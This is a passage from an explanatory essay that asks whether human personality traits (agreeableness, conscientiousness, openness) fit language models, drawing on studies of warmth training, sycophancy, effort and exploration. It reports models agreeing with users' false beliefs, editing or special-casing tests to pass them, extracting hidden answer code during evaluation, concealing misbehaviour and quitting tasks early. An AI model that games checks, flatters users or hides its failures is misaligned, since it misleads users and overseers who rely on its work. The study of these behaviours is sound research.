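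People can also act considerately without feeling concern. The standard checklist for psychopathy, developed by Robert Hare, includes superficial charm. A swindler may remember a client's birthday and ask about her health. Over the years, though, psychopathic people treat others worse than most people do, so their lack of concern does affect their conduct when charm no longer benefits them. That lack may also be less complete than it seems. In a 2013 brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, psychopathic offenders responded less than other men to films of hands being stroked or struck, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to empathize with the people in the films.

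A polite model that lacks concern for others isn't necessarily a kind of psychopath. A swindler is dangerous because he wants his client's money and feels no reluctance to take it. A model may have no comparable desire, in which case its lack of concern wouldn't lead it to exploit anyone.

### What agreeableness costs

In people, agreeable conduct is informative partly because their own interests compete with other people's. Suppose that helping someone brings that person a benefit b and costs the helper c, and that the helper gives the other person's welfare a weight w relative to their own. The helper will help when:

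wb > c

Nadia has a w of 0.8 and Tom has a w of 0.2. Both hold doors open, because doing so has a benefit of 1 and a cost near 0, and anyone who had seen only this would think them equally kind. Driving a neighbour to hospital at three in the morning has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5. Nadia goes because her wb is 8, which exceeds the cost, while Tom's is only 2, so he suggests a taxi.

Much of a chatbot's niceness is courtesy that takes it little effort. It doesn't lose sleep when it answers at three in the morning, or run out of patience when it answers a question for the fifth time. Post-training also tends to favour pleasant replies because raters like them. Behaviour that counts as agreeable in people is therefore often what training made easiest for the model.

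When pleasing a user conflicts with something else, it is usually the truth, the user's longer-term interests or someone else's interests. Many raters would have marked down a reply that told an entrepreneur her business plan will fail. Displeasing people for their own good is therefore better evidence that a model has something like concern than being nice to them is.

Agents with limited resources would allow a test closer to the human one. A researcher could give an agent 100 web searches for its task and see whether it gives any to a second agent that is about to fail. The test would be informative only if giving searches away made the first agent do worse on its own task.

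### One false claim, three replies

Suppose a user writes that her father died of a heart attack last month and that she hardly sleeps. She adds that at least she knows coughing hard would keep her alive if she had one. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and someone who relies on it may call an ambulance too late.

A warm and truthful reply would say how sorry it is about her father and that it makes sense to want something she could do. It would then tell her that coughing won't help and that she should call emergency services at the first symptoms. A warm and false reply would offer the same sympathy and praise her for being prepared. A curt and truthful one would say only that the claim is false and that she should call an ambulance. A rater might score the replies like this, from 1 to 5:

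| Reply | Kind tone | Goes along with the user | Protects the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and truthful | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Warm and false | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Curt and truthful | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Averaging tone and compliance into one agreeableness score gives the warm, false reply 5, the warm, truthful one 3.5 and the curt one 1, so the most dangerous reply ranks as the most agreeable. Adding protection to the average puts the warm, truthful reply first with 4, but the dangerous one still gets 3.7, while the curt one, which might save her life, gets 2. These ratings are invented, but any single score has this problem if a kind tone can make up for a harmful answer.

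The false reply might be a factual error rather than sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. A researcher can check by asking in a fresh conversation whether coughing stops a heart attack. If the model answers correctly there but wrongly to the grieving user, her belief or her distress has changed its answer.

### Training models for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The rewriting instructions, published in an earlier version of the paper,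 *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact and write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, including by validating the user's feelings.

The original and warm versions answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers asked some questions plainly and added to others a sentence expressing a feeling, a relationship with the model or a false belief. The table gives the increase in error rate after warmth training. Small differences between the figures mean little because the figures come from several statistical models.

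| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract mentions error rates increasing by 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four sets of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6. Even these are large for models whose original error rates were between 4% and 35%. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, uses the coughing claim as an example on its page about the study. According to the page, most models reject the claim, but a warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

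Sycophancy explains only part of the loss in accuracy. The warm models' error rate was about seven points higher than the originals' even when the user expressed no opinion for them to agree with. When the user expressed a false belief, the gap grew by roughly another four points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The loss therefore seems to depend on the kind of task, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't know which features of a task cause it.

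To test whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates rose by at most 3 points, and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Prompting models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently than training did.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a reply published in October 2026, used controls trained on the same data and attributes much of the decline to distribution shift rather than warmth, meaning that the conversations differ from what the models had learned from before. The cold models are evidence against that explanation, since they learned from the same conversations and hardly got worse. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth. A short, direct style might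 even protect against errors that training on the original replies would cause. The reply doesn't fully rule out empathy as a cause, because reinforcement learning aimed at empathy still weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs.

The most important detail for agreeableness is that the researchers define warmth by the impression of good intentions that a model's words give users. The experiment therefore increased the appearance of compassion, and the models became worse at protecting the people they comforted. A compassionate nurse might soften bad news about a drug, but she would take more care over the dose if the patient was distressed. The warm models made more mistakes with sad users, so their warm words are poor evidence of concern.

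Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the link between warmth and error. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, as when people tell white lies to spare someone's feelings, so a model may learn that the two seldom go together. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness. The researchers propose training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If that works, the link comes from the training data and isn't a necessary part of being kind.

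### Agreeable characters and sycophantic answers

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it plays an agreeable character. They gave 13 small open models 275 character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every character on 40 agreeableness items. Then, in character, it answered 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The table shows five of the 13 models.

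| Model | Agreement without a character | Average agreement in character | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 40% | −0.48 |

The correlations show that some models play characters consistently, so a character they rate as accommodating also behaves that way. The correlations are weaker evidence about truthfulness, because the prompts asked about opinions, and a model can agree with an opinion without saying anything false. The paper's abstract also overstates the effect, reporting a standardised difference of 2.33 between agreeable and disagreeable characters when the largest in the paper's own results is 1.28.

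Most of the models agreed less often when playing a character than as the default assistant. Llama's default assistant agreed with 36% of the opinions, seven times the average for its characters. The default is apparently more accommodating than a typical character.

The choice of items may also have strengthened the correlation. Shah and colleagues used the questionnaire's trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy scales but left out the other two agreeableness scales, modesty and morality. On the morality scale, agreeing with items about using flattery to get ahead or pretending to be concerned for others lowers the score. A character who says what people want to hear might therefore have scored as less agreeable on the full questionnaire.

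Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a much weaker link between described personality and conduct. Twelve models that had undergone post-training answered Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires and then did five tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** choosing how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and a bad one loses points and ends the game.
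- **Stereotyping:** matching words such as "peace" and "violence" to social groups.
- **Calibration:** answering factual questions and stating a confidence level, which the researchers compared with accuracy.
- **Consistency:** giving the confidence level again after seeing the answer.
- **Sycophancy:** answering yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answering again after a user argues for the opposite.

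Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreeableness matched the human direction more often than any other trait, in 62% of all its links, but this too was within the range of chance. More agreeable people should be more sycophantic. The six larger models showed this pattern, but in the six smaller ones agreeableness went with less sycophancy, and both results were significant.

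Han and colleagues then prompted the models to be agreeable. The questionnaire answers changed so much that the researchers could tell from them whether the prompt was present. Answers to the moral dilemmas helped them tell only a little or not at all, depending on the prompt's wording. The researchers conclude that post-training and persona prompts change how models describe themselves much more than how they act.

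This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, but they compared agreeable characters with abrasive ones, whereas Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with the default assistant. If the default is already accommodating, telling it to be agreeable may change little. The dilemmas also had no objectively correct answer, so someone who changes their mind about one may be open to argument rather than eager to please. Models could answer with only one word, so they could not be kind while disagreeing. Han and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier that did not reason at length before answering, and the largest Qwen model matched the human directions 82% of the time. The gap between how models describe themselves and how they act may therefore be smaller in newer systems.

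### Giving honesty a trait of its own

One response to these problems is to use a different set of human traits. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, who helped propose the social-attention account of extraversion, also developed HEXACO, a model with six traits. It keeps versions of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and rearranges much of what the Big Five puts under agreeableness and neuroticism. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, summarise its scales. The three that differ most from the Big Five are these:

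| HEXACO trait | Narrower scales | Someone with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance, modesty | Flatters people to get what they want, breaks rules for profit, feels entitled |
| Emotionality | Fearfulness, anxiety, dependence, sentimentality | Worries little, needs little support, feels detached from others |
| Agreeableness | Forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility, patience | Holds grudges, criticises, is stubborn, angers easily |

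Ordinary agreeableness questionnaires also support the division. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* (2017) analysed 1,205 people's answers to 104 items and found five groups of items, labelled compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty. Morality and modesty resemble parts of honesty-humility.

The division helps classify the replies to the grieving user. Both warm replies would score high on gentleness, but the false one would score low on sincerity if the model knew it was false. The curt reply would be sincere but not at all gentle. HEXACO agreeableness also contains less tender feeling than the Big Five version, because HEXACO counts sentimental attachment as part of emotionality. Researchers could therefore study a model's flexibility and gentleness without first deciding whether it is attached to anyone.

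*Measure what Matters* (2025) chose HEXACO for model personas partly because honesty-humility often predicts ethical decisions in people. Models seem to distinguish honesty-humility from agreeableness when they describe people. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), a factor analysis of characters simulated by a language model produced one factor for dishonesty, with adjectives such as "sly" and "deceptive", and another for disagreeableness, with "abrasive" and "harsh". But this shows only how a model represents differences between people.

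Jain and colleagues extracted directions in the activations of four small models for each HEXACO trait and for sycophancy. The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion. It was also related to honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty making a model more sycophantic. This is nearly the opposite of what the human trait would suggest, since flattery in people is associated with low honesty-humility. The results are preliminary, and they had not yet tested whether adding or removing any of the traits changes sycophancy.

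The human items would need substantial rewriting as well. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reproduces the honesty-humility questions, including "I think it's wrong to use flattery to get ahead in one's career". A version of that could suit an assistant, but an item about wanting to be seen driving a very expensive car could not. Some sincerity items concern guilt, which is a feeling. HEXACO agreeableness is also hard to apply to a language model, because patience with an insult means little if the insult provokes no anger, and forgiveness requires remembering the offence.

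HEXACO suits language models better than the Big Five because it measures honesty separately from agreeableness, so a kind manner can't mask a dishonest answer. It handles compassion less well, splitting it between sentimentality and a separate altruism scale that belongs to no single trait. Someone who weeps at films and someone who sits up with a sick neighbour may both be compassionate, but only the second kind of compassion, helping others, has an obvious counterpart in a model.

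A researcher could look for that counterpart by varying how much harm a false belief would do while keeping the user's wish for agreement the same. A model that acts as though the user's welfare counts should correct the coughing claim more firmly than a mistake about the capital of Australia. The researcher could then test whether the emotion patterns that responded to a dangerous dose of Tylenol influence how firmly the model objects. If they do, the model has a functional kind of concern, though it might involve no feeling for the user.

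## Conscientiousness: self-control, effort and reliability

A chatbot gives up little by being kind, so its agreeableness is hard to judge. Conscientiousness seems easier to judge because it concerns work, and other people can check whether the work is finished. Questionnaires for the trait consist mostly of descriptions of conduct. *New wine in an old bottle?* explains that the Big Five Inventory-2 divides conscientiousness into three parts, with items such as "likes to keep things in order", "gets things done" and "can always be counted on". A coding agent that names its files consistently, makes the repairs a user wanted and does the same the next day would seem to deserve a high score on all three.

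Conscientious conduct is impressive in people because they have to resist the urge to stop. A student who revises on a sunny Saturday has to ignore her friends' messages, put up with a dull chapter and carry on when she is tired. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* suggests that conscientiousness helps people stay on task when other incentives might distract them, and connects it with effortful control, a temperament trait in children. If the trait is the capacity to keep to a goal despite temptation, boredom and fatigue, a system that has none of these can't show it, however much work it does.

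This objection applies more to industriousness, which takes persistence, than to orderliness. The two traits can occur separately, as in a novelist who writes every morning at a messy desk. *Bedtime Procrastination Partially Mediates the Impact of Personality Characteristics on Daytime Fatigue* describes how less industrious people can end up tired during the day because they leave their work until the evening and go to bed late. Language models don't sleep, so they don't get tired in this way.

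Conscientiousness in humans is also related to feeling. In *Investigating the Relationships Between Basic Emotions and the Big Five Personality Traits*, conscientious people were usually much less sad than others, but conscientiousness did not predict how sad people became in reaction to something. This doesn't make cheerfulness part of the trait, because finishing things may improve people's mood, or a low mood may make it harder to finish them.

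### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, model the struggle against distraction mathematically. They use "cognitive control" for the mechanisms that let people pursue a goal, especially when distractions or strong habits interfere. In the classic example, the Stroop task, participants see the word GREEN in red letters and have to name the colour of the letters. Reading is so well practised that "green" comes to mind first, and answering "red" takes control.

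On their theory, the brain decides how much control to apply by weighing the likely results against the effort:

value of control = Σ P(outcome) × V(outcome) − cost of control

The symbol Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. The probabilities depend on the situation and on how much control the person applies, and the cost rises with that control. Shenhav and colleagues infer the cost from the way people avoid demanding tasks, sometimes giving up a reward to do so. The value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later, discounted by a factor between 0 and 1. Someone who puts off revision may therefore find concentration very costly, care little about the exam or heavily discount anything a month away.

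Suppose a translator can either skim a finished contract or check it thoroughly. The translation has a 60% chance of being good enough if the translator skims it and a 90% chance if they check it. If a good translation is worth 10 and a bad one nothing, skimming is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and checking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus the burden of checking. If that burden is 3, the translator is indifferent. The table shows what translators who find checking more or less burdensome would do as the value of the contract changes.

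| Value of a good translation | Gain from checking | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | Checks | Skims | Skims |
| 10 | 3 | Checks | Checks | Skims |
| 20 | 6 | Checks | Checks | Checks |

All three translators check the most valuable contract, so a client who saw only that job couldn't tell which of them found it hard. The translator who feels no reluctance checks everything. Her diligence is useful to clients, but they can't judge her self-control from it, because she has no reluctance to overcome.

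The theory has some support in people. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that participants invested more control when good performance brought a larger reward, and when the reward depended more on their performance. If a language model's effort also responded to both, that would be good evidence that it makes a similar calculation.

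The formula does not require a competing impulse to be a feeling. Shenhav and colleagues illustrate the Stroop task with a small neural network in which the habit of reading is a strong set of connections from words to spoken responses. Control is extra activation that helps the weaker connections from colours. Language models also have strong habits from training that can conflict with an instruction. It is less clear whether they have anything like the cost in the formula.

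### What effort could cost a language model

Long reasoning is expensive to run, so developers often train models to keep it short. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward in such training:

reward = 1 − λL for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens and λ is a small penalty per token. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 90% of the time with 4,000. If λ is 0.0001, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the short answer and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the long one, so training favours neither. A higher penalty would favour the short answer, even though it is wrong four times as often. The penalty works much like a cost of control, except that it applies only to correct answers.

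Models trained to shorten their reasoning can reason too little about hard problems. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights could cut its reasoning on easy school mathematics by 90% and still get the answers right, but it then reasoned much less on harder problems too. Accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that an equal penalty on every reasoning step severely damaged results on competition mathematics.

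However, the penalty exists only during training. Like the rewards that make a model talkative, it may leave the model with a habit, in this case brevity, and no continuing tendency to weigh effort against results. Raising the stakes is one way to tell the difference, since an agent that does weigh them should work harder when the results matter more.

The available evidence suggests the opposite. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), models decided how to divide work between a person and an AI, and the most accurate division sometimes conflicted with what the person would enjoy. All ten models with countable reasoning tokens used more of them when the two conflicted, but nine of the ten used relatively fewer when the stakes were high. This exploratory analysis doesn't clearly contradict the control theory, because high stakes may have made accuracy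 the obvious priority and further thought unnecessary.

Difficulty has a clearer effect on how much models reason. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) gave six kinds of reasoning task to two open models from OpenAI. The tasks that took people longest also took the models the most tokens. The correlation was about 0.89 and hardly changed between low, medium and high effort settings. More reasoning doesn't always help. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning affected the result mainly on questions that the model answered correctly between about a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

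Shenhav and colleagues expect control to be just strong enough for the task, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents on a high effort setting used far more tokens even on tasks they could already solve on a low one. Users can therefore pay for extra work that achieves nothing. This looks more like obeying a setting than conscientiously judging how much effort the task needs.

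The closest thing to fatigue in language models occurs near the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made quicker decisions as it neared this limit, and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it underestimated how much space it had left (described in Fortune, 2025). Cognition called this "context anxiety". Anthropic found that summarising the earlier text was not enough to stop it in that model, and that starting a new agent with a handover note worked better.

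A fresh start therefore helps such an agent in some of the ways a night's sleep helps a person. But a tired person has less capacity left, whereas Sonnet 4.5 hurried even when it had room to continue, more like someone who rushes an exam after misreading the clock.

### Stopping early and losing track

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, but this alone doesn't show that they give up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks, even though it is equally careful throughout. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the success rate of GPT-5 variants on tasks in simulated physical settings fell from 93% to 7% as the tasks got longer, and Claude 4's fell from 96% to 4%. A constant rate of small errors could explain much of that drop.

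An agent that stops while it still has work to do and the means to do it is more revealing. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, such as publishing a set of linked documents or reconciling invoices. Each task had many smaller goals, and later goals depended on earlier results. A simple program first completed every task to prove it was possible. The models were then allowed somewhat more tool calls than the program had needed.

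On average, models completed 90.4% of the goals on the shortest tasks and 46.8% on the longest. Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model submitted a failed final answer after completing less than a quarter of the goals, with more than half of its tool calls left. This happened in 2.4% of the runs with a failed final answer on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its answer after publishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted attempts. When the system prompted it to confirm that it was done, it submitted its answer again.

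A person who did this would seem lazy, but the model may have misjudged how much work was left, or learned in training that answers of a certain length are usually enough. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), in which 17 models worked on computer tasks for an average of 89 minutes a run, attributes many early exits to models checking their own work poorly. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) suggests that models may fail because they finish before looking at all the available information. To find evidence that the model stopped to avoid effort, one would have to offer a larger reward for the remaining 70 pages and see whether it then carried on.

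Other runs fail without the agent giving up. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, agents often ran out of time after making partial progress. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 of 77 tasks, and only 16.8% of all runs passed.

Models also lose track of earlier work. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the system replaced older parts of the text with a summary when the text grew too long. When a step needed an earlier result, the model's work passed its first check 84.5% of the time if that result was still in the text and 77.2% of the time if the summary had removed it. Further attempts narrowed the gap to about two percentage points, because the models could look the information up again. Forgetting is not itself a failure of conscientiousness, but a conscientious person with a bad memory checks their notes.

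Developers can make a model more persistent by training it on longer examples, but this may not teach it when to stop, which is part of self-control. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on examples of four lengths. Those trained on the shortest gave up too soon, and those trained on the longest often carried on too long. On one text-editing task, the agent trained on the longest examples succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, while one trained on examples half as long succeeded in 5 of 8 and needed fewer steps. The agent trained on the longest examples was better at tasks that required recovery from errors. But on a simple programming task, it would write a working script, notice a small formatting fault and break the script while trying to fix it.

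### Cheating on tests

Some agents finish a task only by breaking its rules. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass automatic tests, so passing tests may become a habit that competes with following the user's instructions. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this conflict in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. They told models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

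GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software projects, but on only 2.9% of tasks that required a single short program. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison came out true. Persistence gave models more chances to break the rules. When they were allowed several submissions with feedback, the average cheating rate on one set of repairs rose from 33% to 38%.

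The wording of the instructions made an even bigger difference. On short programs with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The strict prompt reduced cheating by another OpenAI model, o3, only to 33%. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the loosest prompt no longer told them to pass all the tests, so the cheating was not just obedience to that instruction.

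These results resemble those from the Stroop task, with passing the tests in place of reading the word. A clear reminder of the goal also helps people on that task. But GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the harder repairs under a strict prompt. When Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to quit and flag the problem for a human, that rate fell to 9%, so much of its cheating may have come from having no acceptable way to fail. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

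Cheating can also make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test suite has more than 100 coding tasks. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

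METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. It also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

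### Whether these failures belong to one trait

People who are thorough also tend to be persistent and to keep their promises, which is why psychologists treat conscientiousness as one trait. If language models had a similar trait, models that stop work early would also tend to miss errors, break rules and describe unfinished work as finished. This pattern would hold across tasks, and differences in skill would not explain it.

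Persistence doesn't look very consistent even within one study. The table gives the share of goals each model completed on the longest tasks in four of the businesses that Liu and colleagues simulated.

| Model | Documents | Field maintenance | Finance | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 56% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 85% | 85% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 87% | 69% | 75% | 9% |
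| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 66% | 86% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33% | 5% | 46% | 12% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed the largest share of goals in finance and the smallest in the factory. These figures combine persistence with skill, so Grok's high scores in three of the four columns may reflect either a general tendency to keep going or greater skill at this kind of work.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate varied more between setups than a trait should. It had the lowest overall success rate in this study and cheated more than any other public model in METR's, which might suggest a single trait. But in a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave it 50 of the finance tasks again in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and its success rate rose from 18% to 84%. The tools, the way the program handled long text and the route to the model all changed together, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

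An agent can also be persistent without being thorough. On the longest finance tasks, DeepSeek's model completed 85% of the goals but delivered an acceptable final result in only 7% of cases. It kept working but usually left something missing or wrong. The early exits in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, by contrast, suggest that poor checking can cause an agent to stop too soon. The relationship between rule-following and honest reporting also varies between models. GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated and concealed misbehaviour, whereas GPT-5 usually stopped cheating once it could openly report that a task was impossible.

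The evidence so far therefore slightly favours several separate tendencies over a single one, but most of it comes from comparing studies that used different models and tasks. A stronger test would measure all four tendencies in the same runs. For example, an agent could be asked to update 80 pages, one of which has a faulty automatic check, and then write a report for its user. Researchers could record how many pages it updated, how many of those contained errors, whether it tampered with the check and whether it disclosed in its report what was missing. With dozens of models and several agent programs, a factor analysis would show whether one dimension is enough to explain the results.

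Most of these tendencies can be defined by behaviour alone. An agent is orderly if it keeps files where others can find them, thorough if it catches its own errors, and reliable if it does both week after week. Even industriousness may not require a struggle, since a carpenter who loves her work and rarely wants to stop is still industrious. Following rules and reporting honestly are also behaviours, but they are evidence of conscientiousness only when breaking a rule or hiding a failure would bring some advantage.

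Self-control is different because it requires an impulse to overcome. In the programming tests with contradictory instructions, the pull towards a passing result may be such an impulse. The "desperate" pattern inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected how often that model cheated, so the pattern's activity may be a way to measure the pull. Possible evidence of self-control would be runs in which the pattern is highly active and the model still reports that it can't pass the test honestly. A model that never cheats and shows no sign of the pull is reliable, but it has not had to control itself.

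## Openness: curiosity, imagination and aesthetic feeling

Open people look into things nobody asked about, which goes beyond the conscientiousness needed to finish assigned work. In *Openness/Intellect*, Oleynick, DeYoung and colleagues (2017) call openness perhaps the broadest and most contentious of the Big Five traits. It covers intellectual ability, an interest in art and some ways of thinking related to psychosis.

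Its two aspects cover much of this range. Intellect is engagement with ideas, as when a nurse spends her lunch break working out why two drugs interact. Openness to experience, or openness proper, is engagement with perception, imagination and art, as when a man arrives late for work because he stopped to watch a flock of starlings. A person can be high in one aspect and low in the other, like a mathematician who has no interest in poetry or a painter who finds arguments dull.

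Questionnaires also differ in how much of their openness content concerns feeling. Pytlik Zillig and colleagues put the share at 35% for the NEO questionnaires and lower for the others.

### Ability, curiosity and being moved

A high openness score could mean that a system handles ideas well, tends to seek information, or is moved by what it finds. A woman at an exhibition of old maps might show all three. She might quickly grasp how each map distorts the globe, read every label, and be moved by a map of the village where her grandmother was born. A language model could explain the distortions as well as she can, but that wouldn't show that it wanted to know about them or that any map moved it.

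In people, intelligence and openness overlap only slightly. *Personality and intelligence*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), found a correlation of 0.20 between them, so each accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The overlap is mostly with intellect, the aspect of openness that includes interest in ideas. According to the research group Clearer Thinking, the same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and interest in ideas, and correlations of 0.06 to 0.16 for the other parts of openness. *Intellect as distinct from Openness* (DeYoung, Shamosh and colleagues, 2009), a brain-scan study, linked brain activity during a memory task to intellect but not to openness proper, the other aspect of the trait.

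Ability could distort the measurement much more in models than in people. Some intellect items, such as "Think quickly", describe ability, and a model could truthfully agree with them without being interested in anything. Tests of behaviour have a similar problem, because exploring well requires keeping track of what one has already tried. Models also range from systems that barely write coherent paragraphs to systems that solve research problems in mathematics, so a link with ability that explains 4% of the differences between people could explain most of the differences between models.

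### Curiosity as a bonus for uncertainty

Curiosity has a simple mathematical version, which researchers use to analyse choices between options with unknown rewards. The chooser gives each option a score:

score = Q + φS

Here Q is the reward the chooser expects, S is how uncertain that estimate is, and φ is the size of the bonus for uncertainty. Suppose someone is choosing between their usual café and a new one:

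| | Expected reward (Q) | Uncertainty (S) | Score if φ = 0 | Score if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual café | 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| New café | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Without the bonus, the person chooses the usual café, but a bonus of 1 leads them to choose the new one even though they expect a worse meal there. Any φ above 0.5 reverses the choice.

People don't always pick the option with the higher score. If we put these scores into the choice formula for reward sensitivity, with k = 1, the person tries the new café 27% of the time without the bonus and 73% of the time with it. With a lower k, a person without the bonus would also try the new café more often, but never more than half the time. Psychologists call this random exploration, and they call the kind that comes from the bonus directed exploration. Only directed exploration resembles curiosity, since someone who chooses at random isn't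 looking for anything.

The bonus shrinks as the person learns. Suppose the quality of meals at the new café has a variance of 3. A standard learning rule moves the estimate by a fraction S²/(S² + 3) = 9/12 = 0.75 of the surprise. If the first meal there is worth 6, the estimate stays at 6 and the uncertainty falls from 3 to 1.5. The new café now scores 7.5, and the person goes back to the usual one. If the meal is worth 9, the estimate rises to 8.25 and the person returns to the new café.

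A person may also explore just to eat better later. On their last evening before moving to another city, when information about local cafés is no longer useful, a curious person might still try a new one, while someone who cares only about good meals would go to their usual café. But even curiosity may have a practical purpose. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey, 2017) proposes that people seek whatever will most help them respond well in future, which would make the link between curiosity and uncertainty depend on the environment.

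### Whether models explore when it pays

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated directed exploration (φ) in people and in commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the easier game, players chose ten times between two options with stable average rewards. Models that answered immediately showed less directed exploration than people. Reasoning before each choice increased it, and OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded the human level when set to reason at length.

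The harder game had four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that was poor early on might become the best. People's average φ was about 0.9. For the basic Google and DeepSeek models, φ was negative even when they reasoned, so they tended to avoid the options they knew least about. The newer reasoning models also explored less effectively than people. The same model can therefore look curious in one game but not in another. The difficulty of the game may explain this more than the model's character does.

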